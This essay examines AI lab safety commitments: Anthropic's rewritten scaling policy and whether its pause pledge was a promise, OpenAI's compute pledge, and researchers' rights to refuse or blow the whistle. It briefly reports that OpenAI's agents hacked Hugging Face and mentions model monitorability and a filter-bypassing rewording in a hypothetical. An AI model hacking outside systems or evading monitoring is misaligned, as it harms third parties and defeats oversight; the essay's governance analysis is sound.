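According to Anthropic, the July version was still current on 2 December 2026. The company has kept its existing protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, but it dropped the promise to have stronger ones ready in time. For example, Anthropic now only recommends that the industry adopt security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

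Both the 2024 and the 2026 versions make Anthropic's restraint depend on its rivals, but they set opposite defaults for when it can't tell how close those rivals are. Suppose Anthropic builds ten dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In two cases it can see that no rival is close, in two it can see that a careless rival is about to catch up, and in six it can't tell. Under the 2024 rule it could go ahead only in the two cases with a careless rival, so it had to wait in eight. Under the 2026 rule it has to wait only in the two cases where it clearly leads. The default matters a great deal because Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information about its rivals.

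### The company's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gives is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and help the public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't "actually help anyone". Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen" in February 2026, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

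Anthropic also wrote in its announcement that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models existed by the time they finished. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards that the old policy seemed to require at higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic quotes a report in which the research organisation RAND concluded that the highest security standard is "currently not possible".

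Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that if finding that a model has crossed a threshold might halt the company, its staff have a reason not to find it. He would rather set goals that are ambitious but achievable, and there is some evidence that this works. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, nearly three months early, the company met one of these goals by finishing an internal system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. But a company that sets and grades its own goals can choose ones it expects to meet. Another solution to the incentive problem is to let somebody outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

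Competition seems the better argument. A pause by one company may achieve little, and Williams and Freund think it is better to admit this than to keep a commitment the company won't follow. They also point out that a company with this view should press hard for regulation, and that Anthropic didn't press as hard as its own reasoning implied it should.

The company has since done more. In June 2026 it called for a mechanism that would let labs and governments slow or pause development together, as Quartz (2026) reported. In November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A company that withdraws a promise because it can't reasonably keep it on its own seems to owe at least this much effort towards shared limits.

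### Was it a promise?

The blogger thezvi collected many of the complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in April 2026. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Ulysses. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. In 2023 somebody complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy.

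Defenders reply that the published policy always allowed revision. Hubinger says he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Karnofsky expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and even Habryka grants that Karnofsky's own statements were consistent. Another employee, Drake Thomas, supports the new version but thinks that the 2023 text and many employees, himself included, presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement.

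In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains when a promise is binding. Roughly, you must do something if you deliberately lead another person to expect it, you know they want to be sure of it, you act in order to assure them, and you both know all this. The exceptions are when they consent to your not doing it or you have some special justification. A promise therefore differs from other statements about the future mainly because the person who made it usually needs the other person's consent to change it.

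| | Example | Who can change it | What the speaker owes after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "We'll probably pause" | The speaker, on new evidence | Honesty about the forecast |
| Plan | "We intend to pause" | The speaker, for good reasons | A warning to people who were relying on it |
| Policy | "Our rule is to pause" | Whoever has authority over the rule | Consistent use of the old rule until the change |
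| Promise | "You can count on us to pause" | The person who received it | An explanation, and some repair if that person didn't agree |

Anthropic called its document a policy, but it also used the document to assure people. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic presumably singled out that commitment because it wanted the government to count on it.

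Anthropic's right to revise the policy is the best reason to doubt that this was a promise. If I promise to pay you on Friday unless I decide otherwise, I have promised nothing, and contract lawyers would call the promise illusory. On this reading, Anthropic promised only to follow whatever version was in force and to change it openly through the board, and it seems to have done so.

But the 2023 text gave readers good reason to think that commercial rivalry wouldn't be enough for the company to loosen its rules a lot. The company expected mostly incremental changes, and its example of when it might go further was a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe. People who first relied on the policy after October 2024 had much less reason to think this, since by then the exception covered careless rivals.

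Only those who received Anthropic's promise could release the company from it. The board couldn't, because it acts for the company that made the promise. The trust gave advice, but its consent wasn't necessary. Each employee who took a job because of the policy could release the company only from what it owed that employee. The British government could perhaps have spoken for the British public. The wider public, which stood to lose most from an unsafe model, has no procedure for giving consent. A promise to everybody is therefore almost impossible to cancel properly, so a company that makes one has good reason to name somebody who can release it.

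Anthropic thus seems to have broken a promise to at least some people who relied on the original text or on employees' assurances, though it may still have been right to do so. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should still answer for the breach. These views are consistent. A doctor who misses a friend's wedding to treat an emergency is right to do so and still owes the friend an apology.

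Even people who deny that there was a promise have to accept some duties. Scanlon argues that we should take care not to create false expectations that others will rely on and, if we do, should take reasonable steps to prevent their losses. Warning them early is often enough. Anthropic announced the change before it reached the levels it was worried about, which was much better than announcing it on the day of a dangerous launch. It was less careful in 2023, when it did not correct its employees' stronger claims.

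### Pausing without a promise

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic still delayed its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company put off training by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment, and might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), it had also held back the general release of other models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. Amodei described the training delay as voluntary and not a response to any incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American labs are rarely more than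 a few months apart.

Anthropic's six-week pause is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can be careful without binding itself. In April thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is unclear whether six weeks counts as extended, and the cost is uncertain because Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the news.

But the delay was a plan, and Anthropic could have dropped it in December without seriously wronging anyone. Amodei also writes that he thinks AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a much larger commitment than a six-week delay, and it reads like a prediction about the company's character. Nobody outside Anthropic could establish what it believes, and the sentence gives nobody a right to complain if the company carries on.

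### What an employee owes after vouching for the company

An employee who told a friend in 2023 that Anthropic would pause can't have promised it in the way the company did, because only the company could carry out the pause. The employee's obligations depend on what they told the friend.

Someone who only described the policy should correct the record when it changes. Someone who predicted that the company would stick to it should admit the mistake and try to explain it, because a friend deciding whether to trust the next assurance needs to know why the last one failed. Someone who said "hold me to it" made a personal commitment. They can't guarantee the company's conduct, but others can expect them to use their influence inside it. The philosopher Robert Long makes a similar point about Hubinger, arguing that someone who called the policy a commitment should have fought the change, or should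 now say openly that "we decided to break our commitment".

Long's alternative matters because an employee may honestly come to think that the change is right. Someone who vouched for a promise isn't obliged to argue for a policy they now believe is harmful, but they must acknowledge that other people relied on their word when making decisions, and must not tell those people that they should have read the footnotes. Thomas's statement mostly meets this standard.

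The duty can begin before the company announces anything. According to Thomas, staff had wide access to early discussion of a policy like the new one in January 2025, and to drafts close to the final text for at least three months before it appeared. An employee who had reassured outsiders could therefore have known for a year that the reassurance was doubtful. Confidentiality may have prevented them from describing the drafts, but it didn't require them to keep repeating the old assurance. If a friend was about to take a job because of the policy, they could have told the friend not to rely on that part of it.

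Some employees had also relied on the commitments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, argues that the company used them to recruit people worried about safety, and Thomas agrees that they played some role. A junior researcher who joined because of the commitments and then repeated what they heard from senior colleagues is less to blame than those colleagues. Habryka points out that some of the senior colleagues had helped to write the policy.

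### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work over four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do. A few days later, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests, according to several people familiar with the team.

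OpenAI responded that summer in a letter to US senators, saying that it had committed at least 20% of its 2023 computing power to safety over several years, and that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not a single team. The letter doesn't settle whether OpenAI provided the computing power, but it raises the question of who decides what a company's pledge meant.

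Pettit argues that an authorised declaration creates a group's intention. If he is right, OpenAI's 2023 announcement matters more than its private understanding at the time. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, which supports its reading of the commitment. But it also described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current products. So OpenAI could fairly count other teams' alignment research towards the commitment, but counting everything it calls safety would be hard to justify.

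The schedule was vague too. Four years from July 2023 end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory supply everything in the last few months. The longer it waited, the smaller the share of its computing power it would have to give up as the total grew. If the total has grown tenfold since the pledge, 20% of the old total is only 2% of the new one. Computing power supplied that late would also be much less useful to researchers who needed it in 2024.

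Leike and his colleagues were best placed to complain, since they had built a research programme around the pledge. They could also have released OpenAI from part of it, for example by agreeing that they didn't yet need so many chips. After they left, the people still at the company had less reason to insist that it keep the pledge.

### New people, old promises

When an organisation breaks a promise, the people who decide to break it may not be the ones who made it. Most of OpenAI's board changed within five months of the compute pledge, although Altman stayed, except for a few days in November. Anthropic is closer to the case of one person changing their mind, because Amodei and Kaplan were already among its leaders in 2023, although Karnofsky joined later.

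The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar problem within a single life in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, she may feel that the young man she made the promise to is gone and that the older man can't release her from it.

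If the company made the promise, new directors inherit the duty to keep it or to deal properly with the people who relied on it, though not the blame if it was foolish. This holds even though they promised nothing themselves and so might seem less bound than the nobleman. They are plainly different people from the directors they replaced, whereas it takes some philosophical argument to treat the older nobleman as a different person from his younger self.

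Successors will probably feel this duty less strongly in practice, because they can honestly say they would never have made the pledge, while a founder who drops it has to explain what changed. Outsiders therefore have more reason to want safeguards against an organisation changing its mind than against a person doing so. The nobleman's document shows how such a safeguard might work.

### Making a commitment outlast its authors

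His method was to give someone else control over revocation. A lab could do this by requiring an outside body's consent to loosen a safety commitment, but not to tighten one. Anthropic's trust already has the power to approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports, but it only advises on changes to the policy itself. If those changes required its consent, the trust could act for the public, which can't release the company from a commitment directly. But the trust might refuse to let Anthropic drop a mistaken rule, perhaps because it knows less than the staff do or fears bad press.

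A notice period would burden a lab much less. Anthropic has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, and it announced version 3.0 on its effective date. Ninety days' notice would have given outsiders about as much time with the text as many employees had. The delay would have done little harm in this case, since Anthropic says it was acting before it reached the higher levels. In an emergency, though, it might keep a harmful rule in force for three months, so a lab would need a faster way to make changes, preferably with somebody else's approval. Notice would let people object or stop relying on the promise, but not prevent the change.

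Writing a commitment into the company's charter makes it harder to change, because directors generally need shareholders to approve an amendment. A charter suits a broad purpose better than a test threshold that may be out of date in a year. It also gives the decision to shareholders, who may have the most to gain from dropping the commitment.

Contracts can be more precise. In 2023 Anthropic committed to requiring, by contract, that companies distributing its models adopt similar safety measures. A lab could also bind itself by contract, agreeing to pay a charity or a government a large fixed sum if it released a model without certain safeguards. The charity or government could then sue to enforce the agreement. It could also release the lab from a promise that turned out to be foolish, though it might accept too little money for doing so. A rich lab might choose to pay the fixed sum and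 break its word. But if the promise was mistaken, the fixed sum is also an advantage, because the lab can get out at a cost it has already accepted.

A statute that sets a minimum standard binds every lab, which also addresses Anthropic's complaint about competition. But it is the hardest of these options to correct if lawmakers get the rule wrong. Laws like California's, which require a lab to follow its own framework, offer less protection because the lab can still rewrite it.

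How much protection a commitment deserves depends on why the lab is likely to want to change it. Suppose an outside body would block 90% of changes made under commercial pressure and 30% of changes that correct a real mistake. If four of every ten proposed changes come from pressure and the rest correct mistakes, the body blocks an average of 3.6 bad changes and 1.8 good ones. If only one in ten comes from pressure, it blocks 0.9 bad changes and 2.7 good ones, so it is worth having only if a bad change does more than three times as much harm as keeping a mistaken rule.

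That drawback is probably too great for a detailed testing schedule, but it is easily justified for a promise not to release a model that could help to kill thousands of people. A lab could therefore let its staff revise test methods freely, give public notice before it lowers a threshold, and require outside consent before it drops a commitment to hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic's 2023 policy applied the same procedure to all three kinds of change.

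## What may a researcher refuse to do or disclose?

If no outside body can stop a lab from dropping a safety commitment, the lab's own staff are often the only people who can object in time. Ines, the researcher who wants more caution than her lab, may refuse to help with a release as long as others can still do the work. She could also argue against the release in meetings, give her test results to a regulator, or join a public protest. These actions affect the lab differently and need different justifications.

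### Four ways to object

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished two ways of disobeying a reasonably just government. Civil disobedience is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. The people who do it appeal to principles of justice they think the majority shares. Conscientious refusal is disobeying a fairly direct order. For example, a pacifist who won't join the army may have religious reasons that most citizens reject, and needn't be trying to persuade anyone.

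Rawls assumes that the authorities know about a refusal, and he calls a hidden one conscientious evasion. An engineer who objects to a tool and quietly builds it badly is evading. This is worse for the lab than an open refusal, because the lab can't reassign work that it thinks someone is already doing.

Civil disobedience has to meet stricter conditions. The injustice should be serious and clear, and ordinary appeals should have failed. Both conditions also appear in theories of whistleblowing, which means disclosing wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who can act on it.

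Rawls was writing about states, so his distinction needs some adjustment for companies. A researcher who defies a manager usually breaks a contract rather than a law. They can also resign, which is much easier than leaving a country, so a lab can reasonably ask for some obedience that a state can't. But citizens can vote and go to court, while a lab's staff usually have no vote on who runs it.

| | What the researcher does | Who hears about it | What the lab may lose |
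|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines a task | Usually a manager | One person's work on the task |
| Internal dissent | Argues against a decision | People inside the lab | Time |
| Whistleblowing | Discloses wrongdoing or danger | A regulator, lawmaker, board member or journalist | Control over confidential information |
| Public protest | Opposes a decision openly, usually with others | Everybody | Reputation |

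Researchers can protest without revealing secrets. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They shared their opinions publicly, which is much easier to defend than disclosing their employers' confidential information.

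Internal dissent needs the least justification, and on Collins's account of member duties it is often required. But managers can ignore it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

### What medicine allows

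The debate about refusing to do one's job is most developed in medicine. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, people with a conscientious objection have no duty to participate in an abortion unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury to her. The United States has had similar conscience clauses since 1973.

Conscience clauses have to define participation. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against two Glasgow midwives who objected to supervising and supporting staff who carried out abortions, holding that the clause on abortion covers only hands-on involvement. By that standard, an engineer who puts a model online participates in its release, but the recruiter who hired the engineer doesn't. An evaluator whose report the lab uses to justify the launch is somewhere in between.

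The philosopher Julian Savulescu thinks medicine should allow very little refusal on grounds of conscience. In a 2006 article in the British Medical Journal, he argued that people who won't provide legal and beneficial care that patients want should not be doctors. He says refusals waste patients' time and hurt those who don't know where else to go. He also thinks they are hard to limit. If one doctor may refuse to perform abortions, it isn't obvious why another may not refuse to treat people over 70 because they have already had their fair share of life. Savulescu would tolerate refusals where enough other doctors are willing to do the work.

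Most professional codes compromise. Doctors may refuse, but they should give notice of their objection, refer the patient to someone willing, and never abandon a patient who needs urgent care. This doesn't fully satisfy either side, because a doctor who thinks abortion is killing will see a referral as helping to arrange it, and the patient still has to make another appointment.

The duty to give advance notice of a refusal applies to research almost unchanged. A researcher who won't work on certain capabilities should tell the lab before accepting the project.

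The rule against abandonment also applies to work that is already protecting people. Under this rule, Jonas, who wants less caution, is wrong to refuse to monitor a released model for misuse. The public is already exposed to the model, so he has to continue until somebody can take over. But when Ines refuses to help with a release, nobody loses protection they already had.

Referral fits research badly. It suits people who object mainly to their own involvement, whereas Ines thinks nobody should release the model. If she recruits her own replacement, she helps bring about the release she objects to. She should hand over her files and explain her refusal, but finding someone else is the lab's job. Her duty is weaker than a doctor's because the public isn't entitled to a new model the way a patient is entitled to treatment.

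Savulescu's main argument applies to some researchers too. Someone who takes a job building military drones and then refuses to build them should probably have taken a different job. But the argument doesn't apply to people whose job is to judge whether something is safe, because a reviewer who refuses to approve a model whose safeguards don't work is doing that job.

### Allan McDonald and the Challenger launch

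On 27 January 1986, Allan McDonald was at the Kennedy Space Center as the senior representative of Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Unusually cold weather was forecast for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah feared that the rubber seals in the boosters' joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

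NASA's managers objected strongly to this advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, where one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch over the engineers' objections. NASA wanted the recommendation to launch in writing. McDonald refused to sign it, and Joe Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed it instead and faxed it to Florida. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

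McDonald's refusal was clearly justified, but it had no effect on the launch, because his company could get another signature within minutes. More generally, refusal is easiest to permit when someone else can do the work, but that also means it does little to prevent a mistake.

A veto for McDonald would have solved this, but it would also have let one mistaken person ground the shuttle. Requiring Thiokol to send McDonald's refusal and his reasons along with Kilminster's signature would have been a much smaller change, and it might have been enough. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision didn't know about the engineers' objections, and under this rule they would have known. Labs could adopt the same rule for release decisions. Whenever someone refuses to approve a model and someone else approves it instead, both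 documents would go to the chief executive and the board.

McDonald did more good by speaking up afterwards. At a closed hearing in February, after a NASA manager gave the commission an incomplete account of the discussion, he stood up and told the commissioners that Thiokol had recommended against launching. Thiokol demoted him, then put him in charge of redesigning the joints after members of Congress threatened its contracts.

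### When is whistleblowing permissible, and when is it required?

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known criteria in the early 1980s. On his view, an employee may go outside the company if three conditions hold:

- The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
- The employee has reported the danger to their immediate superior.
- The superior did nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

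The employee must go outside if two more conditions hold:

- They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer.
- They have good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to themselves.

Michael Davis, another philosopher, argued in 1996 that these criteria fit real whistleblowers badly. Many of them speak up after the harm has happened, and many change nothing. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had opposed the Challenger launch, gave evidence to the commission when it was too late to save the crew. (De George could reply that honest evidence might have saved later crews.)

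Davis thinks that whistleblowers are mainly trying to avoid complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong by knowingly contributing to it. On his theory, people must reveal what they know if they learned it through their work for an organisation they joined voluntarily, believe the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and believe their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true. The duty applies even if speaking up won't prevent any harm.

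Suppose Mei tests safeguards at a lab. Her first test of a new model found that 2 of 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeeded, and the lab put that figure in its public safety report. After the release, she finds a simple rewording that succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts. She tells her manager, who does nothing, and the lab leaves the report unchanged.

On De George's criteria, Mei should next go to the officer in charge of the safety framework, and then to the board. If neither acts, she may tell a regulator. She must do so if her test logs would convince an impartial expert and the regulator is likely to get the filter fixed. If the regulator has no staff who can interpret the logs, she has no duty to report the problem.

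On Davis's theory, Mei must reveal the lab's deception of the public if it is a serious wrong, because the misleading figure comes from her work. She would have this duty regardless of the regulator's competence, and even if the filter's failure turned out to be harmless, provided the deception itself was serious. Going to the board first still makes sense, because if the lab corrects the report, she is no longer contributing to a deception.

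The two theories also differ on bystanders. If a recruiter at the lab sees Mei's results by accident, De George's criteria apply to the recruiter just as they do to Mei, but Davis's don't, because the recruiter's work has nothing to do with the false figure. The recruiter may still have an ordinary duty to prevent harm.

Davis seems to ask too little of the recruiter, since someone who could prevent thousands of deaths can hardly justify staying silent by saying they work in a different department. But De George asks too little of Mei when regulators are weak. His criteria imply that the less a government can control a lab, the less the lab's employees are obliged to tell it. It seems best to combine the theories. The danger gives everyone who knows about it a reason to speak if speaking would help, and Mei has a further reason that applies even if it wouldn't.

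Neither theory settles how much Mei should disclose. She can report that the filter fails without publishing the rewording, which would help the people the filter is meant to stop. That risk is a better reason than loyalty for her to go first to the lab, then to a regulator, and only then to the press. But if the danger is immediate, she can't reasonably wait for the next board meeting.

### Google staff and Project Maven

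Public protest can work when it has enough support. In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, pledging not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

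The protest resembled civil disobedience in that the signatories openly appealed to values they believed the company shared, but it broke no law. Another difference is that Rawls's protesters address a majority that can change the law, whereas the signatories, only about 4% of the workforce, were addressing executives. Someone who thinks an elected government should decide how to defend the country might object to such a small group having so much influence. The signatories could answer that they only told Google which work they thought it should turn down, and that the government remained free to hire another company.

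Google removed the weapons pledge on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with democratic governments to support national security. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

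The staff had won a promise from Google but had no control over later changes to it. They might have done better to also demand advance notice of any change, or a requirement that an outside body consent to it, while executives were still worried about losing staff.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. It reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

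A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that they acted "within the working norms of the time" and dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Their individual accounts differ considerably.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face hack. He says OpenAI told him only orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). In the letter, the three add that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, which had no precedent, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood.

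Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people could still detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. This required talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he coordinated the work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from material he shared. He wrote on X that OpenAI had accused him of "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denies. NPR reported that he called the firing "pretextual".

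Wang says she had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting work, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, after she no longer needed it. The executive's messages were mixed in with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

All three deny leaking information for an article in The Information, a technology news site. The article was about techniques in OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor, and they argue that it damaged their own work. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

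OpenAI rejects their account. On 9 October it said that the three had violated "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also accused them of a "significant breach of trust". The company told NPR that each had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI did not fire people for raising concerns.

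OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information, the policies or the dates, and the researchers haven't described in detail what they shared. METR declined to comment on the firings. Forlini reported that OpenAI did not link the firings to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face hack. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says OpenAI told him. No public evidence shows that any of the three leaked anything to the press.

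They may have followed the norms and still broken the policies. Suppose a written policy requires approval for every document sent to an outside evaluator, but during a hectic investigation the whole team sends documents without it. Anyone the company fires for this has broken a rule, but the firing could still be retaliation if the company overlooked the same conduct by people who had caused it less trouble. So it would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. In Wang's case, the record of her requests to IT might resolve much of the question.

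OpenAI's own statements also give some reason to doubt that its policies were clear. The company said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, one of which was that OpenAI should "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". That recommendation probably would not have been needed if the policies were already clear, though OpenAI may have meant only that it agreed in general.

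Retaliation for public protest alone seems an unlikely explanation for the dismissals. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter about slowing development, and Wang had coined the term "pacing" that it popularised. If signing were enough to get someone fired, OpenAI would have dismissed far more than three people. This does not rule out retaliation for working closely with outsiders.

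By their own account, the three weren't whistleblowers, because they believed OpenAI had authorised their outside contacts. De George and Davis both write about disclosures that an employer doesn't want, so they are of limited help in this dispute, which is mostly about what OpenAI had authorised. Unclear rules are bad for the company as well as its staff, because cautious employees may stop having even the conversations with evaluators that the company wants.

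### What an employee may report

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take equity that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million. After press reports about these agreements, OpenAI dropped the terms and told former staff that it would not take their equity. They could then criticise the company without risking that equity, but they still had a duty of confidentiality and couldn't necessarily publish internal documents to support their criticism.

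In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, support open debate, and provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

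Some labs have since adopted parts of this. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Anthropic has a system for anonymous reports, and in the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy it promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. But a lab can revise these policies, and an employee who relies on one may have to trust the company they are complaining about.

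Laws protect employees more firmly, though each covers only certain people and disclosures. The table includes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate |
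| EU whistleblowing law | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others | Breaches of the AI Act and of some other EU laws | Internal channels, public authorities and, under some conditions, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act |

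SB 53 covers fewer people than its supporters had hoped. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Mei would be covered because she tests safeguards, but an engineer who maintains the lab's servers and finds the same flaw might not be. The danger must also meet the law's definition of catastrophic, unless the employee is reporting a violation of SB 53 itself. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report what they reasonably believe is illegal.

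The EU's rules come from a 2019 directive, which has expressly covered reports about the AI Act since August 2026. They are the only ones in the table that can protect someone who goes to the press. The person must usually have reported the problem first and seen no suitable action in time, or have good reason to believe the public is in imminent or obvious danger. These conditions are close to De George's view. The EU's AI Office also has an online tool for anonymous reports.

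The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would go further than SB 53 in some respects. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that there is a problem, and the danger wouldn't have to be catastrophic or illegal. If a company retaliated, the employee could get their job back, with double back pay and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

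But the bill was still in committee in June 2026 and had made no progress since its introduction, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the protections' best chance of getting a vote. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three other federal bills would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Such a regulator would also make reporting more likely to succeed, so more researchers would have a duty to report under De George's criteria.

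Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill protects disclosures to an outside evaluator like METR. If OpenAI did fire Korbak over how he communicated with METR, neither would cover that communication, even if what he said was true and important. He might still be protected if he had also raised a serious danger with his managers and this contributed to the firing. The "Right to Warn" signatories asked for a channel to independent experts. Lawmakers could add one by letting the government approve certain evaluators to receive protected disclosures.

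Employees would still have to show why they lost their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks earlier. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. Outsiders can rarely tell who is right in such cases. SB 53 helps employees somewhat, because once they show that a protected report probably contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons.

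### Is refusing work protected?

None of the three measures in the table protects people who refuse to do something. Ines could safely tell California's attorney general about a catastrophic danger, but SB 53 doesn't stop her lab from firing her for declining to help with the release. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason that isn't illegal.

Some older laws help in particular cases. Federal law requires employers to accommodate religious objections if they can do so without undue hardship, and this can include moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. A committed pacifist could use it to avoid weapons work, but it would probably not help someone who just thinks a particular test was inadequate. Workplace safety law can protect people who refuse tasks that would put them in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but Ines is worried about danger to the public.

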